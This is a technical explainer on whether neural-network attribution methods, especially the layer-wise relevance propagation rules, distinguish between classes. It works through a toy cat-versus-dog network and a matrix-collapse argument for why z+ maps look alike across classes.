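# Whether neural network attribution methods distinguish between classes, and how to test this

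## What would it mean for an attribution map to distinguish between classes?

An attribution method takes a trained classifier, one input and one class, and scores each part of the input by how much it counted towards that class. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or patches, and their scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. Developers use these maps to check whether a model recognises a cat by its markings or by the sofa it lies on, for example. The check works only if the map for "cat" depends on the class "cat". Several widely used methods produce almost the same map for every class, which is sometimes a defect of the method and sometimes a correct description of the model.

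### From pixels to class scores

A neural network classifier consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In most image networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) treat an activation as a measure of how confidently the neuron has detected some visual feature. Neurons in low layers respond to edges and colours, and those in high layers respond to objects and body parts. A convolutional network runs the same detector over every position in the image, so each feature has its own grid of activations, called a feature map, which shows where the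 feature occurs.

The last layer combines the features into one number per class, called the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution method as one that returns a number for each input feature, where the numbers distribute the credit or blame for the model's output. When there are several classes, that output is normally the logit of the target class, which is the class being explained. The target need not be the class the model predicts, so a user can ask for the attribution map for "dog" on a picture that the model labels "cat".

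### The main families of methods

*Playing the network backward* (2026) sorts current attribution methods into gradient, relevance-propagation, class activation and perturbation groups. These groups cover most of the field if we widen the relevance-propagation group slightly.

Gradient methods measure how much the target class's logit changes when each pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced the plain version for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Later variants average the gradient over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) or accumulate it along a path from a blank image to the real one (Integrated Gradients).

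Modified backpropagation methods also send a signal from the output back to the pixels, but they replace the ordinary gradient rule in some layers. These methods include the deconvolutional network that Zeiler and Fergus described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), guided backpropagation, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the logit, dividing it among the units of each layer in turn.

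Class activation methods stop at a high convolutional layer and combine its feature maps. The best known is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It averages the gradient of the target's logit over each feature map A_k to get a weight α_k, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part: ReLU(Σ α_k A_k). The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for some common networks, and software enlarges it to the size of the image.

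Perturbation methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Some hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Others, such as LIME, fit a simple model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the image.

### A cat, a dog and three features

The last layer of a very small network shows what attribution methods have to divide up. Suppose three features are active for one photograph: fur at 2, stripes at 1, and muzzle (a dog-like snout) at 1. Their weights are 2, 2 and −1 for the class "cat", and 2, −1 and 1 for the class "dog". Multiplying each activation by its weight for a class gives the amount that feature adds to the class's logit.

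| Feature | Activation | Adds to cat | Adds to dog | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stripes | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Muzzle | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Logit | | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The model predicts "cat". If these are its only two classes, softmax gives the cat a probability of about 0.73.

Even here the credit depends on a convention. Fur gets 4 points because we compare the picture with one in which fur has zero activation. Sarpong and Commey stress that every additive attribution method needs such a reference point, stated or not, and that no method is free of assumptions. With zero as the reference, multiplying the gradient by the activation and deleting one feature at a time both give scores of 4, 2 and −1 for cat. In a real network, the hard part is tracing the credit through the nonlinear layers below, back to the pixels.

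### What supports cat, and what favours cat over dog?

Fur should come first in an explanation of what supports "cat", since it supplies 4 of the 5 points, but it should not appear in an explanation of what favours "cat" over "dog". Deleting fur lowers the logits to 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so "cat" still leads by one point and its probability is still 0.73. Deleting the stripes instead changes the logits to 3 and 5, and the model predicts "dog". Fur is shared evidence because it raises the scores of both the target class and the contrast class, the one the user compares the target with. The scores 4, 2, −1 correctly describe what supports "cat", and the scores 0, 3, −2 correctly describe what favours "cat" over "dog".

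People tend to mean the comparative question. Miller's survey of work in philosophy and cognitive science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), found that explanations answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", often with Q left unspoken. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture "crow". The beak, feathers, wings and feet explain that label well, but they are a poor explanation of why it chose "crow" instead of "magpie", because a magpie has them too. A better answer would mention the magpie's white colouring.

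This rests on the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Another philosopher, Temple, had objected that the comparative question just means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that answering that question would take a full account of P and a full account of not-Q, which is more than the questioner wants. The dispute matters in practice for attribution because a cat map and a dog map printed side by side contain the answer to "why cat rather than dog?", but the reader has to subtract one from the other by eye, and fur is bright in both.

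Contrastive attribution does the subtraction explicitly. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) explains the margin between two logits, here 5 − 4 = 1, and splits each feature's score into its effects on the two logits. Fur has a shared effect, which cancels in the margin. Stripes are directly contrastive, because they raise one class and lower the other. A whisker feature with a positive weight for "cat" and a weight of zero for "dog" would be one-sided.

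The answer also depends on the contrast class. If we add a third class, "lizard", with a weight of zero for fur, then fur accounts for 4 points of the cat's lead over the lizard. A feature is therefore shared evidence only for a particular pair or group of classes.

Explaining a class's probability instead of its logit implicitly compares the class with the others. With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so fur has no effect on the cat's probability even though it has the largest effect on the cat's logit. With more classes, the comparison is with all the others at once. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes backpropagation from the softmax output as a weighted contrastive explanation, in contrast to backpropagation from the logit.

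### Identical maps with different causes

In the example, a method that returned the same map for "cat" and "dog" would be wrong, because the two classes have different weights for stripes and muzzle. A crude method that scores each feature by its activation alone would make this error, since it gives scores of 2, 1 and 1 for every class in the network.

A sound method can also produce matching maps if the network is different. Suppose fur has weight 2 for both classes, stripes and muzzle have weight 0, and a constant of 1 is added to the cat's logit. The logits are again 5 and 4, but the correct scores are now 4, 0 and 0 for both classes. This network uses the same evidence for both classes, and its logit for "cat" is higher only because of the constant, which belongs to no pixel. A user who sees only the photograph, the logits and two matching maps cannot tell whether they come from this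 network with a sound method or the original network with a broken one.

According to *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), a faithful method "should be giving different explanations for different decisions". This common premise holds only where the model used different features for those decisions, because faithfulness means how well a map reflects what the model actually used. The paper's test partly allows for this by comparing the highest-scoring class with the lowest-scoring one, on the ground that the two seldom depend on similar features. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that no ground-truth attributions exist, so a map cannot be checked against a correct answer.

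Sometimes two maps look identical only because of how they are displayed. If fur has weight 2.5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and no other feature counts, the scores are 5, 0, 0 for "cat" and 4, 0, 0 for "dog". The model predicts "cat" only because of that one-point difference. But software usually rescales each map to fill the same range of colours, which makes these two identical. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argues that normalisation can hide such a difference in size between two classes' guided backpropagation maps.

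### Three meanings of "class-discriminative"

Papers call a map or a method "class-discriminative" for three different reasons, and a method can have one of the properties without the others.

One meaning is that the map changes when the target class changes. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) defines class sensitivity as a method's ability to distinguish between competing labels on the same input, and *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) also treats sensitivity to the output class as a property worth measuring and improving. This is easy to check, because it takes two maps of one image and no knowledge of where the objects are, but it is a weak requirement, because a program that scattered random dots in a different pattern for each class would meet it.

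Selvaraju and colleagues use the word differently, to mean that the map should "localize the target category in the image". In their example, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the cat map should highlight the cat and not the dog. Testing this requires knowing where each object is, and it assumes that the model's evidence lies on the object. Rao and colleagues note that networks also rely on context, so a faithful cat map may have to highlight a sofa in the image. Conversely, a two-class model may rely mainly on the features of one class, and *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) cautions that maps for the other class can still look valid at first sight.

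In the most demanding sense, an attribution map distinguishes between classes if it marks the features that decide between the target class and a contrast class. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, describe the discriminative pixels as a subset of the input and observe that pixels outside this subset can also receive high relevance. Williamson and colleagues express the idea with sets. If fur and stripes raise the score for "cat", and fur and muzzle raise the score for "dog", then removing the second set from the first leaves stripes. This does not always match the logit margin. If fur has weight 2.5 for one class and 2 for the other, the set rule discards fur, while the margin credits it with the difference that settles the prediction.

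A map that covers the whole cat, fur included, identifies the right object but doesn't show which features distinguish it from a dog. A map of what favours "cat" over "dog" can highlight just a few stripes on the flank, leaving most of the cat unmarked. Zhang and colleagues use different tasks for these two aims. Drawing a box around a dominant object rewards maps that cover it fully, while pointing at one object among several rewards selective maps. Even a perfect contrastive map can seem insensitive to the class if the display shows only the size of the scores. Swapping the roles of cat and dog changes 0, 3, −2 to 0, −3, 2, and the two maps would look identical in such a display.

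Gu and colleagues use all three meanings in one paper. They want the objects in a map to correspond to the target class, they describe maps that are almost identical across classes as non-discriminative, and they design their own method to find the pixels that distinguish one class from the others.

### Why photographs of one object hide the problem

When a single cat fills the image, a method that only finds the foreground produces a convincing map for the class "cat". Its map for "dog" would highlight the same animal, but a user who looks only at the map for the predicted class never sees this. Zhang and colleagues call their pointing task "trivial for images with large dominant objects", so they also score a harder set of images, in which the target is small and another category is present.

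ImageNet, which many of these classifiers were trained on, gives each photograph one label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) argues that many of the photographs contain several objects, or one object with several valid labels. The single label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the photograph, and often it does not name the most prominent object. An attribution map that highlights the most prominent object may therefore highlight a different class from the labeled one.

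A photograph of a cat and a dog exposes a method that finds only the foreground, because such a method highlights both animals for both classes. The test does not settle every case, though, because both animals have fur. In the example network, fur adds to the cat logit wherever it occurs, so a faithful map of what supports "cat" must give some credit to the dog. Rao and colleagues raise this difficulty for a tiled image containing two dogs of different species. The features of one dog influence the logit for the other, so it is unclear whether a map that marks both dogs is unfaithful to the model. A map of what favours "cat" over "dog" would leave the fur of both animals blank.

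## How does layer-wise relevance propagation turn a class score into a map?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the target class's logit among the units of each layer in turn, until every pixel has a score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and defined it by constraints on how the portions must add up. Many formulas satisfy those constraints, so LRP is a family of rules. The choice of rule affects how much of the difference between two classes reaches the pixels.

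### From one logit to the pixels

The user runs the network forward on the image, stores all the activations and picks a target class. The output unit for that class starts with a relevance equal to its logit, which is 5 for "cat" in the example network, and every other output unit starts at zero. If the network ends in softmax, the user removes it first, as Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues do in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (2019). A map for "dog" needs a second run, which starts with 4 at the dog's output and 0 at the cat's. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) also redistributes the score of each possible class separately.

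To see how the sharing works, write a_j for the activation of unit j and w_jk for the weight that connects it to unit k in the layer above. In the forward run, unit j contributes z_jk = a_j w_jk to unit k. In the backward run, unit k already has a relevance R_k and passes a portion of it to each unit that fed it. In the simplest rule, the portion for unit j is

R_j←k = (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) · R_k.

Adding up the portions that unit j receives from all the units above gives R_j. The same two steps then repeat one layer down.

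Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, as Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small window, and the unit that supplied that activation usually receives all the relevance.

The portions that leave unit k add up to R_k, so every layer has the same total, and the pixel scores sum to the logit. Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law. The cat's map sums to 5 and the dog's to 4. Bias terms, the constants that neurons add to their sums, break the equality. If the denominator includes a bias b_k, the portions add up to R_k(1 − b_k/z_k), where z_k is the sum including the bias. In the earlier network where only a constant separated "cat" from "dog", the cat's map would therefore sum to 4, and the remaining point would be assigned to the constant.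 Bach and colleagues allow users to spread this remainder over the inputs, but that would assign the pixels a point that came from the constant.

The target class affects this calculation only through the starting values and the weights of the last layer. Below that layer, the fractions z_jk / Σ_i z_ik use activations and weights that are the same for every class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the backward pass as a chain of matrices, one per layer, applied to a vector that selects one logit. For a given photograph, the matrices below the last layer are identical for "cat" and "dog", so the two maps can differ only because the last layer divided the two logits differently among fur, stripes and muzzle. The lower layers can enlarge or shrink that difference.

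### Why conservation is not enough

A map can obey the conservation law and contain no information about the class. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples. One map spreads the class score evenly over all pixels, and the other puts the whole score on the first pixel. Both maps sum to the score, but each would look the same for every class in the network.

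Bach and colleagues give a subtler example, a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For "cat", it would give fur 2.86, stripes 1.43 and muzzle 0.71. These sum to 5, but the muzzle seems to support "cat" when it actually lowers the cat's logit. They reject such a rule as unrealistic for many problems because it gives every input's share the same sign as the prediction.

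### The rules

The table gives the fraction of R_k that each rule passes to unit j. A raised plus or minus marks the positive or negative part of a number, and n is the number of inputs to unit k. In the last row, x_j is a pixel value, and l_j and h_j are the lowest and highest values the pixel can take. Most rules include any biases in the sums in their denominators.

| Rule | Fraction of R_k passed to unit j |
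|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_jk / Σ_i z_ik |
| Epsilon | z_jk / (Σ_i z_ik + ε · sign(Σ_i z_ik)) |
| Alpha-beta | α · z⁺_jk / Σ_i z⁺_ik − β · z⁻_jk / Σ_i z⁻_ik, with α − β = 1 |
| z+ | z⁺_jk / Σ_i z⁺_ik |
| Gamma | a_j(w_jk + γw⁺_jk) / Σ_i a_i(w_ik + γw⁺_ik) |
| Flat | 1 / n |
| Bounded input | (x_j w_jk − l_j w⁺_jk − h_j w⁻_jk) / Σ_i (x_i w_ik − l_i w⁺_ik − h_i w⁻_ik) |

LRP-0 treats positive and negative contributions alike and divides each by their sum, which can be close to zero. If a unit receives contributions of 100 and −99.9, their sum is 0.1, and the fractions are 1,000 and −999. Small differences between large numbers can then dominate the map.

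The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator to keep the fractions bounded. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, so the map no longer sums to the logit. Units whose inputs nearly cancel lose most of their relevance, which makes the map sparser.

The alpha-beta rule avoids the small denominators by dividing positive and negative contributions separately. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, and a common setting is α = 2 and β = −1. Sixt and colleagues use a minus sign and require α − β = 1, as in the table, so the same setting becomes α = 2 and β = 1. Using α = 2 and β = 1 in the version with the plus sign triples the total relevance at each layer where units receive contributions of both signs, and turns evidence against the class into evidence for it.

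When α = 1 and β = 0, the two conventions agree, and for non-negative inputs they give the z+ rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions. Excitation backprop, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses the same rule.

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) proposed the gamma rule as a compromise. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged. The rule equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows.

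The flat rule ignores both weights and activations and spreads a unit's relevance evenly over its inputs. It suits the lowest layers of a convolutional network, where each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, warn against using it in fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from all the units below. In the last layer of the example, it would give fur, stripes and muzzle 1.67 points each for "cat" and 1.33 each for "dog", so only the total would still depend on the class.

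Pixels need a separate rule because, unlike ReLU outputs, they can be negative after the usual rescaling, and a black pixel can matter as much as a white one. The bounded-input rule (zB) compares each pixel with the value that would most reduce the sum in the neuron above it, which is the lowest possible pixel value if the weight is positive and the highest if it is negative. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1 and a neuron has a weight of −1 for a pixel with value 0. LRP-0 assigns the pixel no relevance, because 0 times −1 is 0. The bounded-input rule gives it a numerator of 1, because the neuron's sum would have been 1 lower if the pixel had been white.

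### The cat and the dog under five rules

Applied to the last layer of the example network, the rules give these scores for fur, stripes and muzzle.

| Rule | Cat (logit 5) | Dog (logit 4) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, 2, −1 | 4, −1, 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 3.81, 1.90, −0.95 | 3.76, −0.94, 0.94 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.64, 1.82, −0.45 | 3.56, −0.44, 0.89 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 6.67, 3.33, −5 | 6.4, −4, 1.6 |
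| z+ | 3.33, 1.67, 0 | 3.2, 0, 0.8 |

LRP-0 returns exactly what each feature adds to the logit. The z+ rule divides the logit in proportion to the positive contributions. For the cat, these are 4 from fur and 2 from stripes, so fur gets four sixths of the logit of 5 and stripes get two sixths. For the dog, they are 4 from fur and 1 from the muzzle, so fur gets four fifths of the logit of 4 and the muzzle gets one fifth.

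Fur has the highest score for both classes under both rules, as it should in a map of what supports each class. LRP does not explain why the model prefers "cat" to "dog" under either rule in this table.

The z+ rule also removes the evidence against each class. In the cat's map, the muzzle has a relevance of 0, although it lowers the cat score by one point. Stripes likewise get 0 in the dog's map. When the target changes from "cat" to "dog", stripes and muzzle change sign under LRP-0. They only switch between zero and positive relevance under z+, and fur, the brightest feature, hardly changes.

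The alpha-beta rule with β = 1 keeps the opposing evidence but distorts its size. The rule fixes the total negative share at β times the logit, and the muzzle gets all of it, −5, because it is the only negative contribution. A muzzle that lowered the logit by only 0.01 would get −5.99.

A negative logit causes a different problem. Suppose a third class, "lizard", gets 0 from fur, 1 from stripes and −3 from the muzzle, for a logit of −2. LRP-0 returns 0, 1 and −3. The z+ rule passes the whole −2 to stripes, so the only feature that supports "lizard" appears as evidence against it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that a negative logit can invert the sign of every score in an alpha-beta map. This affects comparisons between classes, because classes to which the model gives a low probability often have negative logits. Gu and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing their random classes from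 the model's top 100 predictions, which kept the starting score positive.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

In ReLU networks without bias terms, LRP-0 gives the same map as a much simpler method, which multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel. To see why, divide each unit's relevance by its activation and call the result c_k = R_k / a_k. An active unit's activation equals the sum of its inputs, so the LRP-0 rule becomes

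R_j = a_j Σ_k w_jk c_k, and therefore c_j = Σ_k w_jk c_k,

where the sums run over the active units. This is the ordinary rule for sending a gradient backwards through a ReLU network. At the output, c equals 1, which is also the gradient of the logit with respect to itself. So c_j is the gradient at every unit, and the relevance of a pixel is its value times its gradient. If the network has biases and the denominators include them, the two maps still match, but they no longer sum to the logit.

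A second layer for the example network makes this concrete. Let the picture consist of two patches, flank and head, each with value 1, and let the features be

- fur = flank + head
- stripes = 2 · flank − head
- muzzle = 2 · head − flank

These give the activations 2, 1 and 1, as before. For "cat", LRP-0 splits fur's 4 points equally between the patches. The 2 points for stripes become 4 for the flank and −2 for the head, and the muzzle's −1 becomes 1 for the flank and −2 for the head. The totals are 7 for the flank and −2 for the head. Substituting the features into the formula for the cat's logit gives 7 · flank − 2 · head, so the gradient gives the same scores. The dog's map is −1 for the flank and 5 for the head. In this small network, LRP-0 separates the two animals more clearly at the pixels than at the features, because fur's equal shares no longer dominate.

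### Gradient shattering

Gradients are harder to interpret in deep networks. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, and its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the number of these linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, so each region may be tiny. Two nearly identical photographs can then have almost equal logits but very different gradients, which researchers call gradient shattering.

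The small network shows one such jump if the flank stays at 1 while the head brightens from 1 towards 2. The stripes unit's activation falls towards zero, and the unit switches off when the head reaches 2. The cat's logit passes smoothly through 3 at that point, but the LRP-0 map changes abruptly. Just before it, the flank scores 7 and the head about −4. Just after it, the flank scores 3 and the head 0. The stripes unit was adding 4 to the flank's score and subtracting 4 from the head's while its activation was close to zero. These amounts cancelled in the logit but not in the map. A deep network has many units near their switching points, so its LRP-0 map is a speckled mixture of positive and negative scores.

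The other rules reduce this effect. The epsilon rule makes a unit's portions shrink along with its activation. The z+ rule keeps every fraction between 0 and 1, and it gives the flank a relevance of 1 and the head a relevance of 2 on both sides of the switching point described above. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions such as the very top layers of a network.

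Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested these rules on VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer image classifier, with a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog. With LRP-0 in every layer, the maps are too intricate to compare easily, and the high scores fall in the same areas for both animals. With the z+ rule (the alpha-beta rule with α = 1) in every layer, the maps look clean but also mark the same areas for both. LRP-0 therefore keeps the information about the class, but in a form that is hard to read. The z+ rule gives readable maps but loses much of that information over many layers, which is why some developers now use different rules in different layers.

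### What Deep Taylor Decomposition was meant to justify

Montavon and colleagues observed that people had chosen among the LRP rules mainly by heuristics. Their framework, Deep Taylor Decomposition, was meant to derive the rules from a standard piece of mathematics. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a sum with one term per input. If the function is zero at the reference point, which is then called a root point, the terms can serve as relevance scores:

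f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at the root point) · (x_i − root_i).

For an image classifier, a good root point would be the same picture with the object blurred out. Finding one for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, and shattered gradients make the terms of the Taylor expansion noisy. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. A single active neuron is a linear function, so its root points are easy to find, and each way of choosing one gives a propagation rule.

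The z+ rule comes from reducing all the inputs with positive weights by the same proportion until the neuron reaches zero, while the other inputs stay as they are. The resulting input is the root point. For "cat", fur drops from 2 to 0.33 and stripes from 1 to 0.17, while the muzzle stays at 1, so the logit is 0.67 + 0.33 − 1 = 0. Multiplying each drop by its weight of 2 gives 3.33 for fur and 1.67 for stripes, and the muzzle gets nothing because it did not change. For "dog", fur drops to 0.4 and the muzzle to 0.2, while stripes stay at 1. The z+ maps for the two classes therefore use different reference points, whereas LRP-0 uses the same one for both, with every feature at zero.

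The framework also explains why the z+ rule discards opposing evidence. Montavon and colleagues call a map "consistent" if it sums to the score and has no negative values. They acknowledge that the second condition assumes a model without contradictory evidence. That assumption suits the function they start from, which is zero when an object is absent and positive when it is present, but it suits a classifier less well, since a muzzle can raise one class's logit and lower another's.

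In their first experiments, Montavon and colleagues trained such a detector, a network with a single output, to give 100 when an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9, and 0 when it contained no digit from 0 to 3. The maps put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Because the network had only one output, the experiment could not show whether a map changes with the target class.

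### Is relevance equal to activation?

To apply the framework below the top layer, we need to know how a unit's relevance depends on the activations beneath it. Gu and colleagues object that the framework assumes relevance equals activation, and that this is true only at the last layer, where the user sets the relevance to the logit. The example supports their objection one layer down, where fur has an activation of 2 but its relevance for "cat" is 4 under LRP-0 and 3.33 under z+.

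The version that Montavon and colleagues use for large networks needs only the weaker assumption that a unit's relevance is its activation times a roughly constant factor. The factor's size doesn't matter because it cancels out of the propagation rule, but the factor must stay roughly constant when the activations change. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that it does, because it depends on the activations only through two nested sums that dilute the effect of each activation.

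The example has little dilution. Under z+, fur's factor for "cat" is 3.33 / 2 = 1.67. If the muzzle's activation rises from 1 to 4, the cat's logit falls to 2, fur's relevance falls to 1.33, and the factor falls to 0.67, although fur has not changed. A layer with thousands of units would dilute a change in any one of them much more, but moving to a root point changes many units at once.

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the factor can be constant only within one linear region of the network, so the root points must lie in the same region as the input. The rules don't ensure this. In a test of 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained three-layer network, every rule they tried produced some root points outside the region. With the gamma rule at γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points even had the same gradient as the input. A test on an untrained network is weak evidence of how often this happens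 in practice, but one counterexample refutes a general guarantee.

They also proved that Deep Taylor Decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input, the noisy map it was supposed to improve on, if the root points stay fixed within each linear region. If the root points move with the input, they can be chosen to produce any map. The derivation therefore cannot show that the z+ rule describes the model correctly, although the rule may still be useful.

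Gu and colleagues proved that, under the framework's own assumption, including all the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion gives the same propagation rules, so the first-order approximation is not what makes the maps alike across classes. Samek, Arras and colleagues still suggest the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer as a default for an unfamiliar ReLU network, though they note that it tends not to be selective enough on typical image classifiers.

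## Why do some propagation rules give every class nearly the same map?

The common default of using the z+ rule in every hidden layer produces maps that barely depend on the target class. Gu and colleagues showed this in 2018 on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They applied the bounded-input rule to the pixels and the z+ rule in all higher layers. For each photograph they made four maps, one for each of the model's top three predictions and one for ten classes drawn at random from its top 100. The four maps were almost identical and marked the same foreground object.

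The similarity among the top three maps proves little, because a model's top predictions are often similar classes, such as three breeds of dog, and may rest on the same evidence. The map for ten random classes is more informative, although combining ten classes averages out some of their differences. Gu and colleagues judged these maps by eye and did not measure their similarity.

### Do ReLU masks and pooling switches fix the map?

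Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity to the forward pass, which determines which ReLU units are active (the ReLU mask) and which unit has the largest value in each max-pooling window (the pooling switch). A unit with zero activation contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance under the rules they used. Neither does a unit whose value is not the largest in its pooling window. The masks and switches are the same for every target class, so the same pixels can receive relevance whichever class the user picks. Gu and colleagues conclude that the pattern in the map is independent of the class.

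But masks and switches only determine where relevance can go, not how much arrives there. In the example network with two patches, all three features are active and there is no pooling, so both patches can receive relevance for both classes. LRP-0 still assigns more relevance to the flank for "cat" and to the head for "dog". Gu and colleagues accept that the amounts may differ slightly between classes, but the masks don't explain why the difference would be only slight.

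They also apply their explanation to the plain gradient, which uses the same masks and switches. However, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the gradient map of a trained VGG-16 changes greatly with the target class. Sixt and colleagues likewise reject masks and switches as the cause. The masks do help explain why each photograph gets its own map.

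### How a chain of z+ layers loses the class

Sixt and colleagues trace the problem to the fractions that the z+ rule uses. The backward pass is a chain of matrices, and each column of a matrix lists the fractions that one unit passes to the units below it. Under the z+ rule, no fraction is negative and each column sums to 1.

Suppose a layer has two units above and two below, and its matrix has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). "Cat" depends only on the first unit and "dog" only on the second, so the two classes share no evidence and their starting vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows both vectors as they pass through three such layers. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

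| Layers passed | Cat | Dog | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.923 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | 0.9999 |

Each layer divides the gap between a vector's two entries by five, so after ten layers the gap would be about one ten-millionth of its original size. The classes had no evidence in common, so the method is wrong to give them matching maps.

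Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be a sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit. The matrices must have compatible, bounded dimensions and no columns of zeros. If the limit also has no columns of zeros and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product A₁A₂…Aₙ approaches a rank-1 matrix as n grows.

A rank-1 matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives c · (γᵀv), which is c times a single number. Under the z+ rule, that number is the logit, so after a full collapse to rank 1, the cat's map would be 5c and the dog's map 4c. Rescaling the maps for display would remove this difference. The vector c still depends on the photograph, because the z+ fractions contain the photograph's activations, so a collapsed map can outline the animal convincingly.

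The proof can be pictured geometrically, with each column of A₁, the matrix nearest the pixels, as an arrow. No entry is negative, so the arrows all point into the positive quadrant and span a cone. Each column of A₁A₂ is a sum of those arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Each further layer produces a new cone inside the previous one, and the theorem's conditions ensure that the cones narrow to a single line. In the two-unit example, the cone is about 23 degrees wide after one layer, 5 degrees after two and 1 degree after three. The layers near the output distinguish the classes, but they can only change the direction within the narrow cone set by the lower layers.

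A vector can leave the cone when some of the fractions are negative. In the cat and dog network, the cosine similarity between the two classes' LRP-0 scores falls from 0.67 at the features to −0.46 at the patches. Under the z+ rule, it is 0.87 at both levels.

The z+ figure doesn't rise, because this layer's columns are at right angles, a case the theorem excludes. The z+ rule passes all the relevance of stripes to the flank and all the relevance of the muzzle to the head, so the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layer does not narrow the cone.

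### Convolutional layers collapse more slowly

Columns at right angles are common in convolutional networks. A 1 by 1 convolution combines the feature maps separately at each position, so a unit passes relevance only to units at the same position. Sixt and colleagues explain that the collapse then also happens separately at each position. The mixture of features at each position becomes fixed, but the relative brightness of positions can still depend on the class.

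Larger kernels overlap, so relevance from different positions mixes, though more slowly than in a fully connected layer. The mixing is considerable in ResNet-50 because its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, and a few 3 by 3 convolutions connect most of that grid.

The theorem describes an infinite product of matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. To estimate how quickly a finite product converges, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the shapes of VGG-16's layers, treating every convolution as 1 by 1. The product of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, within rounding error, after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly. Trained matrices may behave differently from random ones, so evidence that this happens in practice has to come from tests of trained networks.

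### What happens in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 200 validation images.

The random-logit test, a target-switch test, compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. It measures their structural similarity (SSIM), which is based on local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. The methods that collapse scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example on VGG-16, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical.

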